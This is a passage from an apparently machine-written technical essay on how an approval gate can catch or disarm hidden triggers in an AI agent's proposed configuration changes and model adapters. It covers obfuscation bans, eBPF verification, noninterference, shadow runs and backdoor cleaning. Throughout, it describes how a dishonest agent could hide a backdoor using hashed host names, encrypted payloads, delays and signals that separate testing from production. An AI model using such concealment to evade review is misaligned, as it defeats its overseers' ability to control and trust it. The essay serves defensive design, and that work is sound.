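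The proof assumes that the defender has labelled examples of the trigger, drawn from the same distribution as the attacker's. A reviewer who receives only an adapter has no such examples. If the trigger were one random 128-bit value, a single example would reveal it, but the theorem does not show how to get that example from the weights. It also does not establish whether a reviewer would notice that there is a backdoor.

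Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers between 0 and 1,023, and the payload was a fixed sentence. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. The hard rule multiplied each number by a secret factor, added up the results and checked whether the remainder after division by 1,024 was at least 512. The table shows how accurately the attacker's model and the defender's model applied each rule to new lists after training with 10,000 triggers, compared with 50% for guessing.

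| Model | Easy rule, attacker | Easy rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

Both rules were secret, but the attacker could install only the easy one, and the defender recovered it almost as accurately as the attacker had installed it. On the lists used in training, the attacker's models matched the hard rule with 82% to 87% accuracy, so they had memorised many of the examples without learning the rule. The hard rule is too small to be cryptographically secure. Kaneko relies instead on it being hard to learn with the usual method of training neural networks, which both sides used.

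In a second experiment, which bears on the assumption about examples, the defender had to find its own examples with an existing tool that searches a model for likely triggers. The trigger was any input that contained every phrase in a secret set of one to ten. With one or two phrases, this worked as well as having correct labels. With three to eight, it typically took about three times as many examples, and with ten it mostly failed. The tool had the advantage of searching for inputs that produced the known payload, whereas a reviewer at a gate usually does not know what harmful output to look for.

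### Why the origin of a weights file matters

These results mean that an inspector can learn more from the provenance of a set of weights, or how they were produced, than from the weights themselves. What an agent could hide depends on which parts of that process it controlled.

| How the weights came about | What the agent controlled | Could they hide a cryptographic backdoor? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent submitted a finished file | Every weight | Yes, and a reviewer may be unable to find an input that activates it |
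| The agent ran an agreed program on agreed data | The random numbers | Yes for random-feature networks, unknown for language models |
| The company trained on the agent's examples, with its own random numbers | The inputs and their labels | Not ruled out if the agent fitted the inputs to a secret key, but Kaneko knows of no attack that does this |
| The company trained on its own inputs, with its own random numbers | The labels | No, against a reviewer with enough labelled examples |

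A gate is therefore much more effective if the company trains the adapter itself and accepts only training examples from the agent, not weights. The company should keep those examples, because any that plant a backdoor are the labelled examples that Kaneko's defender needs, although somebody still has to recognise them. The company can also record a hash of the trained file, so that the gate can check that the file in the diff is the same one.

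When a company has to outsource training, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest asking for a cryptographic proof that the trainer followed the agreed program. The proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, unless the company supplies them itself or several servers generate them jointly, which is safe as long as at least one server is honest. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training alone. The method suits a trainer who only provides computing power and is much harder to apply when the trainer also decides how to train the model.

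Controlling the process does not keep out ordinary backdoors. Poisoned examples can still train a model to react to a host name or a style of writing, even when the company runs the training itself. An adapter also depends on the model beneath it. If the company downloaded that model as a finished checkpoint, the company is in the same position as the bank in the loan example, however careful it is with the adapter.

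## Can a gate simply refuse what it cannot read?

A gate can reject every proposal that the proposer hasn't shown to be safe, so it doesn't have to determine whether an unreadable block is harmful.

### Why the hardness results allow refusal

The theorem about compute-and-compare programs even pushes a gate towards refusal. Let q be the chance that the gate accepts a well-obfuscated program with a harmless payload. No efficient reviewer can tell that program from one of the same size with a harmful payload, so the gate accepts the harmful one with a chance of at least

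q − 2ε

where ε is negligible. A gate that wants to let through fewer than one in a thousand of the harmful programs must therefore reject practically all of the harmless ones too.

Honest authors lose little if a gate refuses what it cannot read. The theorem limits what a reader can learn from the obfuscated text, but an honest author also has the plain text and can submit that instead. Undecidability doesn't rule out refusal either.

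The proposer can often supply in one line what a reviewer would need hours to find. For the hashed host name, that line is "prod-01", which the reviewer only has to hash and compare. For the parity condition, it is n² + n = n(n + 1). A large 3SAT formula may have no one-line proof, because Sheridan and Sherr proved that every resolution proof for their random formulas is extremely long. If the gate requires the proposer to prove that a branch is dead, the proposer faces that difficulty instead of the analyst.

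### Browser stores that ban obfuscated code

Google has applied a rule like this to Chrome extensions, small programs that add features to the browser, since 1 October 2018. According to Chromium Blog's *Trustworthy Chrome Extensions, by default* (2018), the Chrome Web Store, which then had more than 180,000 extensions, stopped accepting new ones with obfuscated code that day and gave existing ones 90 days to comply. The ban also covers code that an extension fetches from the web. Google said that obfuscation made reviews much more complicated, and that over 70% of the malicious and policy-violating extensions it blocked contained obfuscated code. It added that obfuscation slows programs down and doesn't stop a determined reader from copying them.

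The 70% is the share of blocked extensions that were obfuscated. We can't infer from it what share of obfuscated extensions were malicious, so we don't know how many honest developers had to rewrite their code. Up to 30% of the blocked extensions had no obfuscated code, and a readability rule alone would not have stopped those.

Google still allows minification, which shortens names and removes spaces and comments but leaves the logic intact. It interprets the term fairly broadly: in Ch and Dunk (2025), *Question about Chrome Extension file naming and source maps*, a Google employee tells a developer that random file names also count.

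Google's current *Program Policies* go further than the original ban. A reviewer must be able to work out everything a Manifest V3 extension does from its submitted code. The extension may load data from elsewhere but, with narrow exceptions, no logic, and it may not contain an interpreter that runs commands fetched as data. Google may reject an extension if its reviewers cannot determine its full functionality. An extension may still fetch a remote file that controls which features are switched on, if the package contains the code for all of them. A reviewer can then read every branch without knowing which one will run later. None of the changes announced in *Chrome Web Store policy updates* (Walton, 2026) affects the readability rule.

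*Mozilla bans Firefox add-ons with obfuscated code* (BetaNews, 2019) reports that Mozilla followed with its own ban on 10 June 2019. Mozilla asks for more evidence than Google does when a tool has minified the code or combined several files. Its *Source code submission* policy requires the original source, build instructions, and the lockfile, which lists the exact version of every library. The reviewer builds the add-on from these, and the result must match the submitted add-on exactly. This stops an author from showing the reviewer clean source code while submitting a package with a backdoor. The same comparison, made on a clean machine, might have exposed SUNBURST, which attackers inserted during the build.

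Mozilla's *Add-on Policies* puts the burden of proof on the author. Add-ons may use potentially dangerous functions only in ways that are "demonstrably safe", and authors may have to rewrite code that reviewers cannot verify.

Neither company seems to have published a count of the malicious extensions its ban kept out, so there is little direct evidence of how well these rules work. The rules have not obviously deterred developers. Bay (2026), in *Chrome Web Store updates*, reports that reviews took longer because submissions increased. Google has since sped up its reviews and set a default limit of two extensions per publisher.

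### How the Linux kernel checks a program

Store reviewers rely partly on judgement, whereas the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, applies a fixed procedure. Users can extend the kernel with small programs in a format called eBPF. A faulty program could crash the whole machine, so a component called the verifier checks each one before it runs and rejects any it cannot show to be safe.

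The Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* describes a check in two steps. The verifier first maps the possible jumps between instructions and rejects programs with unreachable instructions or loops, though newer kernels accept some loops if the verifier can show that they end. It then simulates the program along every possible path and tracks what each register, a slot that holds one value, could contain. After the test "value > 8", for example, it records a minimum of 9 on the path where the test succeeds and a maximum of 8 on the other. A program may read bytes 12 and 13 of a network packet only on a path where it has already checked that the packet has at least 14 bytes. To save time, the verifier skips a path if it has already accepted a more general case.

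This procedure works without finding a trigger's value. If a program branches on a hash that the verifier cannot predict, the verifier follows both branches and requires both to be safe. It treats a decoy branch behind an opaque predicate the same way, unless its simple records show that the branch can never run. An encrypted payload fails because an eBPF program can decrypt bytes as data but cannot run the result as new instructions.

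However, "safe" has a narrow meaning here. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) lists the properties the verifier aims to establish. The program accesses only the memory it is allowed to, treats data as the correct type, releases the resources it acquires, stops, avoids undefined operations such as division by zero, and stays within its working space. These properties all concern crashes and hangs, so a program that discarded network packets only on prod-01 could satisfy every one of them.

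Researchers also disagree about how much the verifier protects against a hostile author. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* says the verifier is meant to catch programming errors in code that a trusted administrator installs, while *eBPF Security in the Wild* (2026) treats it as the main barrier against untrusted programs. A gate meant to guard against hidden triggers has to be designed on the assumption that the author is untrusted.

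### Letting the author supply the proof

The verifier keeps simple records, so it rejects some safe programs. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that writes u bytes into an 800-byte buffer and then writes at most 800 − u bytes into the remaining space, so it never writes past the end. The verifier records that the second write starts somewhere between 0 and 800 and has a length between 0 and 800, but not that the two numbers are linked. It adds the two maximums, calculates that the write might reach byte 1,600, and rejects the program.

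Proof-carrying code, which George Necula described in 1997, offers a way round this. The recipient publishes a safety policy and a procedure that turns any program into a logical statement which, if true, guarantees that the program obeys the policy. The program's author proves the statement and sends the proof with the program. The recipient derives the statement from the program itself and checks the proof against it. Finding a proof can take ingenuity and a lot of computing time, but checking one is mechanical, and the recipient does not have to trust the author. If somebody alters the program on the way, either the proof fails the check or the altered program still obeys the policy.

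Sun (2025), in *Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*, proposed a limited version for Linux. When the verifier cannot confirm that a step is safe, the kernel writes down P, what it knows about the path so far, and C, the condition that would make the step safe. A program outside the kernel then has to prove that "P and not C" is impossible. In the buffer example,

P: 0 ≤ u ≤ 800

C: u + (800 − u) ≤ 800

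and the proof consists mainly of cancelling u. It takes 33 steps and 852 bytes, because 20 of the steps deal with conversions between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers.

The recipient still has to trust the proof checker. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in the roughly 5,000-line checker written for Sun's system. For some kinds of proof step, it accepted whatever conclusion the proof's author supplied, and the researchers showed that a forged proof could get an unsafe program into the kernel. Their replacement, Keel, comes with a machine-checked proof that it accepts only valid arguments. That guarantee assumes, among other things, that the verifier has stated the condition correctly. A gate of this kind still requires trust, but concentrates it in a few components that people can examine closely.

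### Four rules for a configuration diff

These precedents suggest rules that a gate could apply to an agent's proposals.

The agent should write its settings in a restricted declarative language, which describes the desired result and cannot carry out arbitrary steps. If the language has no unlimited loops or recursion, as with the existing configuration language Dhall, evaluating the settings always finishes. The gate could restrict the language further by allowing only conditions that compare an observed value with text written out in full, with no arithmetic or hashing on that value. A tool can then list everything the configuration could do. If the conditions mention k host names, there are k + 1 cases to consider (two in the logging example), one for each name and one for all other names.

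| Host name | Logging level |
|---|---|
| prod-01 | warning |
| Any other name | debug |

A configuration that tests three facts, each against four values, has at most 5³ = 125 cases. The gate can check every case against a written requirement, such as "no machine may switch its log off", without a list of the company's machines.

The configuration should not load code from outside or decrypt anything that it will run or apply as a setting. Encrypted passwords can stay if they go straight to the service that needs them and no condition depends on them.

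The proposer should explain every constant long enough to be a hash, a key or an encrypted block. For a hash, the proposer should supply the original value or file so the gate can recompute it. The gate should accept only hash functions for which it is infeasible to find two inputs with the same hash. Otherwise a dishonest proposer could prepare two such inputs and disclose only the harmless one. SHA-256 meets this requirement as far as anyone knows, but MD5 does not.

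Finally, every reference to an outside file or library should include a hash of the content the gate reviewed, a practice called pinning. Otherwise, the content can change after the gate has accepted it, as the dependency did in the event-stream case.

Extra layers of concealment do not help against these rules. Sharif and colleagues noted that hash functions and decryption routines could make a program look suspicious. They expected malware authors to avoid this by wrapping the program in a commercial protection tool, since legitimate software also uses such tools. The wrapper is therefore weak evidence of malware, but a gate that requires readable proposals can reject it without anyone determining what is inside.

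### Eighty innocent diffs and one trigger

A gate that refused everything it could not read would also block legitimate configurations, which often contain unreadable strings. Lockfiles contain hashes of libraries, and many companies store encrypted passwords next to the settings that use them.

Suppose a gate receives 1,000 diffs. One contains a trigger with a hashed host name and an encrypted payload, and 80 others contain legitimate opaque content. If the gate flags everything opaque, it flags 81 diffs. A reviewer who spends 20 minutes on each needs 27 hours to review them all, and will probably stop paying attention long before the end.

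Suppose that 60 of the 80 innocent diffs contain only hashes of libraries and other files, 16 contain encrypted passwords, and 4 contain something else, such as a compiled helper program. (These numbers are invented.) If the gate requires the original file for each hash, a tool can clear the 60 diffs automatically. For the passwords, the gate can check that the company's password store issued each encrypted block, without showing the password to the reviewer.

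| What the gate requires | Innocent diffs flagged | Total flagged | Chance that a flagged diff contains the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opaque content | 80 | 81 | 1.2% |
| The original behind each hash | 20 | 21 | 4.8% |
| Also a match for each password | 4 | 5 | 20% |

The remaining five diffs take an hour and 40 minutes. Mozilla's method could clear the compiled helper too, if the proposer supplies the source code and the gate builds it.

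The diff with the trigger stays in the pile throughout. If the agent supplies nothing, the gate rejects the diff, and if it supplies a false value, the hashes don't match. If it supplies the true value, "prod-01", it reveals the host name and lets the reviewer decrypt the payload.

The gate must also check how the program uses each hash. An installer checks a downloaded file against a genuine pin. If the program checks the host name against a hash, it is testing its environment, whatever explanation comes with the hash.

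The AI reviewer in the earlier calculation would flag about 220 of these 1,000 diffs and would probably still miss the trigger. Refusal works better because recognising that something is opaque is much easier than judging what it does. A simple search for long random-looking strings could still overlook opaque content in an unusual format. The restricted language is a better safeguard, because a configuration that cannot hash or decrypt anything has no use for such content.

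### What a readable proposal can still do

The plain logging example passes all four rules. The table of cases shows the reviewer that prod-01 will keep a shorter log, but somebody still has to decide whether that is acceptable. If the company has no written requirement for logs, a tool has nothing to check the table against, and a tired reviewer can overlook one bad case among 125.

A proposal can also contain a deliberate bug. In *Jekyll on iOS* (2013), Tielei Wang and colleagues at Georgia Tech tested this on Apple's App Store. Apple reviews apps before it releases them and does not let them download new code. The researchers submitted a news-reading app with planted memory errors, and Apple approved it. Once the app was installed, they sent it data that exploited the errors and made it run pieces of its own code in an order no reviewer had seen. On the researchers' own devices, the app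 could post tweets, take photographs and send text messages without the user's knowledge.

Every instruction the app ran was in the file that Apple reviewed, so a ban on encrypted or downloaded code would not have helped. A proof of memory safety, or a language that gives programs no direct access to memory, would have prevented this attack, but neither prevents logic errors. For example, a rule meant to delete logs more than 30 days old might delete newer ones instead because its comparison sign is reversed. The gate needs to detect such an error whether or not the agent made it on purpose.

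Instructions in ordinary language are the biggest gap for an AI agent. A prompt such as "Leave out details that the operators will not need" is readable, but its effect depends on the model. The model might write a long log on test-07 and a short one on prod-01, though the prompt mentions neither machine. Even a clear sentence can have very different effects on two models, as peralice found with successive versions of Fable.

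Chrome's ban on interpreters that run fetched commands has no good equivalent here. A language model that follows instructions it finds in emails and web pages is an interpreter of this kind, and an agent that could not respond to outside text would be of little use. A gate can send prompt changes to a human reviewer and retest them whenever the company changes the model. But it cannot get the kind of guarantee that the table of cases provides, because nobody can list everything a model might do with a sentence.

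### The useful proposals that refusal loses

A gate that rejects whatever it cannot verify will reject some good proposals, just as the eBPF verifier rejects some safe programs. Jia and colleagues found 72 changes in open-source projects where developers had rewritten a safe program to satisfy the verifier. In 27 of these, the developers had to simplify or split a program because it was too complicated for the verifier to analyse. One data cache needed only two programs in principle, but its developers had to write seven.

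Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, reproduced 235 rejections and found that 44 of them, or 19%, involved correct source code. The causes included the compiler, the test environment and the verifier itself. Both groups started from known problems, so their figures do not measure the share of all safe programs that the verifier rejects.

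Proofs can make it possible to accept many programs that would otherwise be rejected. Sun reported that his system could verify 403 of 512 previously rejected programs, a figure Starovoitov (2025) quoted in a reply on the kernel developers' mailing list. Starovoitov asked why Sun's collection contained about 1,500 program files when the figure covered only 512, so the success rate may not apply to the rest.

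Clear explanations of why a program was rejected also help models repair it. Zheng and colleagues gave language models 75 rejected programs to repair. On the first attempt, Qwen3.6 27B repaired 22 when given the verifier's own log and 38 when given a message showing where the program had lost the required proof. GLM 5.2 improved from 28 to 38. Neither is among the strongest models of late 2026. An agent that can revise its own configuration might recover more of its rejected proposals if the gate reports which rule each one broke.

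A restricted language has a larger drawback that better explanations cannot remove. It can express a logging level or a list of permitted tools, but not a new task loop or a new way of handling memory, which are the kinds of change that *Ouroboros* and similar agents are built to make. A gate that accepted only declarative settings would reject all such changes. A company could let settings through automatically and send ordinary code to a slower review, but that review would have the weaknesses of any that depends on reading. Nobody appears to have measured how many of an agent's useful proposals would fit within such rules. A company could estimate this by applying the rules to the diffs it has already accepted.

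Letting an agent resubmit rejected proposals also carries a risk, which depends on the kind of check. If the gate relies on a sound proof, a hundred attempts give a dishonest agent no better chance than one, because no proof of a false statement exists. If it relies on a reviewer who misses a bad proposal 1% of the time, and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of a hundred gets through is

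1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The operator of a gate that sends code to a human or AI reviewer therefore has a reason to limit the number of attempts, even though the limit will also block some honest repairs.

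## Can a gate disarm a trigger it has not found?

A gate can also treat every proposal in a way that would stop a trigger from working, without deciding whether there is one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none. Unlike handwashing, most of the defences below have drawbacks even when a proposal contains no trigger.

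### Withholding the value

An environment check cannot succeed on a value that the program never receives. Suppose the company runs the agent's configuration in a container whose host name is always "agent". The hashed check in the logging example then computes the hash of "agent" on every machine and never finds a match, and the encrypted version cannot derive its key. A trigger written for the name "agent" would also fire in the sandbox, where a tester could see the payload run.

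A configuration may legitimately use the host name, for example to print it at the start of each log line. The harness can instead add the name after the configuration has produced the line.

In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer gave this idea a precise form, called noninterference. Let P(h, x) be what the configuration does when the host name is h and everything else it receives is x. The host name does not interfere with the configuration if

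P(h, x) = P(h′, x) for all h, h′ and x.

The plain logging example fails this test because P gives "warning" for prod-01 and "debug" for test-07. A configuration that never receives h passes automatically.

If the configuration has to receive the host name, an information-flow tool can track how the name is used. The tool labels the host name and everything computed from it, including a hash, a key or a decrypted text. It also labels every setting that the program assigns inside a branch whose condition carries the label. Without this second rule, it would miss the logging example, where the program never computes "warning" from the host name and uses the name only to choose a line. The tool rejects the proposal if a label reaches a setting. It does not need to identify which name the condition looks for, so hashing that name does not hide the trigger from it.

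Such a tool also rejects some harmless proposals. If both branches of a host-name test set the log level to "debug", the name has no effect, but the tool still labels the setting and rejects the proposal. A company can permit particular flows, such as from the host name to the text of a log line, but a reviewer then has to check that nothing later reads the log and acts on the name.

### What still gets through

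To behave differently in production, a program needs only one bit of information, and the host name is just one place to get it.

| Source | How it can differ in production | What the company can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | The date is later than the date of the test | Supply a fixed or rounded clock | Some tasks need real deadlines |
| Latency | Nearby servers answer faster or slower | Return every answer after the same delay | Calls take longer |
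| Data content | Records are more numerous and more varied | Test on copies of real records | Masking private details leaves traces |
| Incoming messages | Real people write them | Filter or reword them | The agent needs most of their content |

Adding random delays hides latency differences less well than making the delays equal, because averaging many measurements removes most of the noise. If the company adds noise with a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds, the average of 400 measurements has a standard error of only about half a millisecond.

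The clues in the content of the work are probably the hardest to hide from an AI agent. In *EvalDetectBench*, models could often tell a test from real use by reading a transcript, and hiding the host name would not remove most of the clues they had.

Even a partial restriction on what a program can read helps, because it leaves the reviewer fewer inputs to try. The earlier obfuscated program received the host name and the time, and trying every input would have taken 5,000 years at one run a second. If the company withholds the host name and rounds the clock to the hour, the program can receive only 8,760 inputs in a year. The reviewer can run it on all of them in about two and a half hours and see everything it will do, without understanding its code.

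The value may also come from outside. Kaneko excludes from his theorem any backdoor that queries a remote service to check whether an input is a trigger, and treats it as a matter of controlling the network boundary. A configuration that cannot open a connection cannot make this query. If it needs some connections, the company can allow only a short list of addresses, but an allowed service that carries other people's text, such as email, can still deliver the answer.

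### Making test and production identical

If the configuration can detect no difference between the sandbox and production, it cannot behave well in one and badly in the other, except by chance. Operators can remove differences by making the sandbox more realistic, but it is often easier to make production plainer, with the same fixed host name, container, and memory and processor limits as the sandbox.

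Testing a configuration with real passwords and access tokens gives it access to production before it has been accepted. Substitutes prevent this but introduce a difference from production that the program can observe. The company can avoid both problems by giving the configuration the same placeholder in testing and in production. A separate program, outside the agent's control, inserts the real token when a permitted request leaves the machine.

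The company can use a shadow run for the remaining differences. The old configuration keeps doing the work while the proposed one receives copies of the same live inputs. The harness compares their outputs, then discards those from the proposed configuration. If the shadow container is named prod-01, the logging trigger fires and the shorter log shows up in the comparison.

How long the shadow run should last depends on how rare the trigger is. If a fraction f of live inputs would activate the payload, and the inputs are independent, the chance that n inputs miss it is

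(1 − f)ⁿ

A run of 30,000 inputs has about a 5% chance of missing a trigger that reacts to one input in 10,000. Any shadow run that ends this month will miss a trigger that depends on a message arriving next month. The company can set the shadow container's clock forward to look for date triggers, but it has no copy of next month's messages.

Discarding the outputs creates another weakness. An agent that sends an email in a shadow run gets no reply, and one that changes a database record may find the old value when it looks again. The company can simulate these responses, but each simulation can also look artificial. Shadow runs therefore suit a logging script much better than an agent that mostly corresponds with people.

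### Scrambling what the program reads

Chip designers have a similar problem, since they often buy parts of a design from suppliers whose work they cannot fully check. In 2011 Adam Waksman and Simha Sethumadhavan, at Columbia University, proposed scrambling the inputs of an untrusted component while it runs, so that a trigger fixed in advance does not receive the value that would activate it. They considered triggers activated by elapsed time, by a single value and by a sequence of events.

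They stopped triggers that count by resetting the component's power at intervals no longer than the period for which engineers had tested it, so that a counter either reaches its target during the tests or never does. They encrypted data to stop triggers that respond to a single value. A memory controller stores and returns numbers without interpreting them, so a small trusted circuit can combine each number with a random one before storage and reverse the step afterwards. They stopped triggers that respond to a sequence by reordering events or inserting dummy ones.

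An arithmetic unit needs meaningful numbers, but it can sometimes work on numbers other than the original inputs. To square 6 without sending it to the unit, a trusted circuit can multiply it by a random number such as 5, have the unit square 30, and divide the result, 900, by 25, the square of 5, to get 36.

In simulations with the standard SPEC 2006 benchmark programs, these measures slowed the processor by less than 1% on average. That figure applies to components with fixed, simple interfaces, so we can infer little from it about how scrambling an agent's inputs would affect the agent's performance. Waksman's later design also included a monitor to catch payloads that ran despite the scrambling.

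Two of the measures carry over to an agent fairly well. The company can restart the agent's programs at least as often as the gate did in its test and clear their storage each time, so that no program can use a count to wait until the test is over. This conflicts with giving the agent a memory, because a saved note can hold a count. The company can also replace machine names, user names and record numbers with random substitutes and restore the real ones in the output. If prod-01 appears as "m-4821" today and "m-0377" tomorrow, a program can still group log lines from one machine within a day, but the hash of the substitute name doesn't match the stored hash, and a key derived from that name is wrong.

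Ordinary text is harder to handle. Having another model reword each incoming message would break a hashed check, but it would also damage error codes, addresses and quotations, and a trigger that depends on the message's meaning would still work. Adding small random changes to a classifier's inputs is no better a defence against a planted backdoor, because, as Goldwasser and colleagues point out, an attacker can alter the model's answers on a whole neighbourhood of inputs around the chosen one with no noticeable loss of overall accuracy.

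### Writing the change again from its purpose

A hidden trigger works only if it is still present when the program runs. If the gate discards the submitted text and has somebody else write the change, it removes the trigger without having to find it.

The agent states the purpose of its change in plain language, such as "Record less detail on busy servers, to save disk space". A person or a separate model receives that sentence and the current configuration, but not the agent's diff, and writes a new diff. The gate then reviews and tests the new diff. A stored hash, an encrypted block or a page of odd arithmetic in the agent's diff never reaches the running system.

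This differs from asking a model to simplify the submitted code, which can carry the trigger over or introduce new errors. It works only if the statement is too plain to hide anything. An instruction to "include the following 64 characters exactly" would bring back the stored hash, so the gate should reject statements that contain code or unexplained strings. An instruction to reduce logging on prod-01 would also bring back the trigger, but it would be visible in the statement.

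The writer is the weak point. If it is a copy of the model that wrote the proposal, it may have the same faults or aims. It may also follow any instructions aimed at it in the statement. Even an honest writer may misunderstand the purpose, and one sentence can leave out much of what makes a proposal good. A company that rewrites a new memory system from a short description pays for the work twice and may get a worse system. Nobody appears to have measured how often rewriting removes planted triggers from an agent's proposals, or how much of the proposals' benefit it loses.

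### Cleaning a model without finding the backdoor

Goldwasser and colleagues have proved that a version of rewriting works on model weights for certain tasks. They only query the untrusted model, then compute their own answer from its outputs, so their methods work even against backdoors that nobody can detect by reading the weights.

They start from a 1980s method for correcting programs that are usually right. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo one million but is wrong on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To add 20 and 30, the user picks a random number, say 7, and has the program compute 20 + 7 and 30 − 7, then add the two answers, 27 and 23. All three calls are right about 61% of the time, so repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer almost always gives 50.

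Scattered errors are easier to handle than errors chosen by an attacker. An attacker could defeat this correction by making the program fail only on pairs that add up to 50, one pair in a million, because the last call always adds such a pair. The theorems about models therefore have to allow for errors that an attacker has placed.

Goldwasser and colleagues call a defence secure if its output is practically the same whichever sufficiently accurate model the attacker supplies, so the attacker gains nothing by choosing one such model over another. The defender can check the model's accuracy on a random sample of examples. The defence also requires the true answers to follow a certain kind of rule, an assumption the defender generally cannot verify.

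### How the strongest version works

The most complete result covers yes-or-no facts, each coded as +1 or −1, when every combination is equally likely. Any function of these facts can be written as a weighted sum of products of them. A function is τ-heavy if each weight is either zero or at least τ in absolute value.

Suppose a model receives 30 facts about a server and should answer "warning" whenever the first fact, that the server is busy, is true. The correct rule has a single weight, of size 1, on the first fact. If a backdoor reverses the answer for one combination of all 30 facts, about one input in a billion, the weight on the first fact remains almost exactly 1, and every other product of the facts gets a weight of about two in a billion.

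The defender runs the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which queries the model on chosen inputs and lists the products with large weights. Here it lists only the first fact. The defender then estimates that fact's weight from its own labelled examples and builds a new model. The new model ignores the other 29 facts, so it cannot contain the backdoor.

In the general case, let h be the heavy function close to the true answers and f the submitted model, and suppose each has a mean squared error of at most ε₀. The root-mean-square distance between f and h is then at most 2√ε₀. If ε₀ ≤ (τ/6)², this distance is at most τ/3, and no weight in f can differ from the same weight in h by more than that. A product that belongs to the rule therefore has a weight of at least 2τ/3 in the submitted model, and any other product has at most τ/3. The attacker cannot move a product across that gap without making the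 model too inaccurate, so every model the attacker could submit gives the same list.

### What the method demands and what it loses

For yes-or-no answers, the theorem requires the submitted model to be wrong on at most (τ/12)² of inputs. It then guarantees that the cleaned model's error rate is at most slightly above four times that limit. In the example with a single weight of 1, the limit is 0.69% and the bound for the cleaned model is about 2.8%.

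The accuracy requirement is much stricter for more complicated rules. A defender who could learn the rule just as quickly from random examples would not need a suspect model. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore point to rules that depend on about log₂ n of n facts. Their method recovers these rules quickly, and nobody knows how to learn them quickly from random examples alone. With 1,024 facts, such a rule depends on up to ten of them and τ is 2/1,024. The submitted model can then be wrong on at most about one input in 38 million. Few trained models are that accurate, and confirming that accuracy would take a very large number of examples.

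Another version handles numerical predictions and cleans one answer at a time. If the right answer is a linear function of n measurements, the defender picks two random inputs on a straight line with the suspicious one, runs the model on both, and uses the two outputs to calculate the answer for the suspicious input. Each point, taken alone, is uniformly random over the whole range of inputs, so a backdoor that affects few inputs will rarely affect either point. The defender repeats this and takes the median of the results.

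This needs no labelled examples, and the number of questions does not grow with n. But extending a line magnifies small errors. In the basic theorem, the guaranteed error is 20n times the model's usual error, so with 100 measurements, guaranteeing an answer to within 1 unit requires a model that is usually within 0.0005 units. The attacker can still choose where in the guaranteed range the answer falls. If the true data contain only honest noise, a refined method removes any systematic bias and somewhat reduces the error factor. For polynomials of degree d, the factor grows roughly as (nd²)ᵈ, which is 160,000 for n = 100 and d = 2, before constants.

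No such method can beat retraining on every task. If the true answers follow no pattern, a model's answers on some inputs give no information about the others, and the defender can do no better than collect examples and retrain. The theorems also assume that inputs are spread evenly over their range, which English text is not. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their work as preliminary evidence that such techniques could help real systems. For an adapter that changes a language model, their work suggests a direction for research but does not provide a procedure that a gate could run today.

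Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, studied the related problem of hostile inputs to an honestly trained model. They found that for classifiers, neutralising such inputs is possible exactly when detecting them is. For generative models, where many outputs can be correct, they constructed tasks in which, under cryptographic assumptions, a defender can neutralise hostile inputs but cannot detect them. The tasks are artificial, but the result suggests that language models may leave more room than classifiers do for neutralising hostile inputs without detecting them.

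### Cleaning methods in practice

Engineers already clean models without these proofs, mostly by training them a little more on trustworthy data. Choudhary and colleagues tried this against their own backdoor, using 1% of the original training set. After 20 passes through the data, the backdoor's success rate fell from 60.8% to 21.9% in one traffic-sign classifier, but stayed at 99% or higher in two classifiers trained on CIFAR-10.

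*TARE* (2026) found similar differences with a single cleaning procedure. Fine-tuning left a mean attack success of 1.5% on backdoors from BackdoorBench, a standard benchmark, and 36.9% on backdoors the researchers installed themselves. Another method, NAD, trains the suspect model to imitate a "teacher", a copy that has had extra training on clean data. It removed none of 14 backdoors at first, because the teacher still had the backdoor. With a better teacher, it removed 13. The researchers also disclose that their defender had been using the images the attacker poisoned, with the labels corrected, which inflated their results.

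Thorough cleaning can damage a model that has no backdoor. According to *LoRA as Oracle* (2026), NAD and another method, I-BAU, removed backdoors well but lowered the accuracy of clean models by 20 to 31 percentage points on average, while two gentler methods preserved clean models but only partly removed the backdoors. In the paper's own tests, its method did better on both counts, but it looks for a backdoor before repairing anything, so it still depends on detection.

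*ServeGuard* (2026) proposes confinement instead of cleaning. The operator publicly declares a monitor, and the publisher of the weights proves that the weights satisfy a mathematical relation limiting the channels that this monitor cannot observe. Proving that a change to the weights is small or simple is not enough, because a hidden payload can be both. An attacker can use similar algebra, for instance to remove a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

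All of this evidence concerns models from outside. A company that trains its agent's adapters itself has less need of cleaning.

### Limiting what an accepted change can do

Ordinary software security offers several ways to contain a payload that gets through. The oldest is least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975. Under this principle, every program gets only the permissions its task needs.

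In the logging example, the harness could accept only the levels "info", "debug" and "warning", and check this when it applies the setting. A payload that decrypts to "off" would then fail, even though nobody could read it beforehand. Separate permissions can stop the process that sets the level from opening network connections or changing other files. Least privilege does not stop a payload that stays within the process's permissions, such as one that sets the level to "warning" on prod-01. Similarly, an agent that answers customers' email must be able to send email, so a payload in its configuration can use that permission too.

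In a staged rollout, the company applies the change to a few machines first and to the rest only if nothing goes wrong. If 50 of 5,000 machines receive the change on the first day, a trigger that fires everywhere except on test-07 harms 50 machines instead of 5,000. A trigger that fires on only one machine has a 1% chance of firing in that stage if the company picks the 50 at random. A trigger can also be delayed until after the last stage. SUNBURST's dormant period of up to two weeks, for example, would have outlasted a one-day trial.

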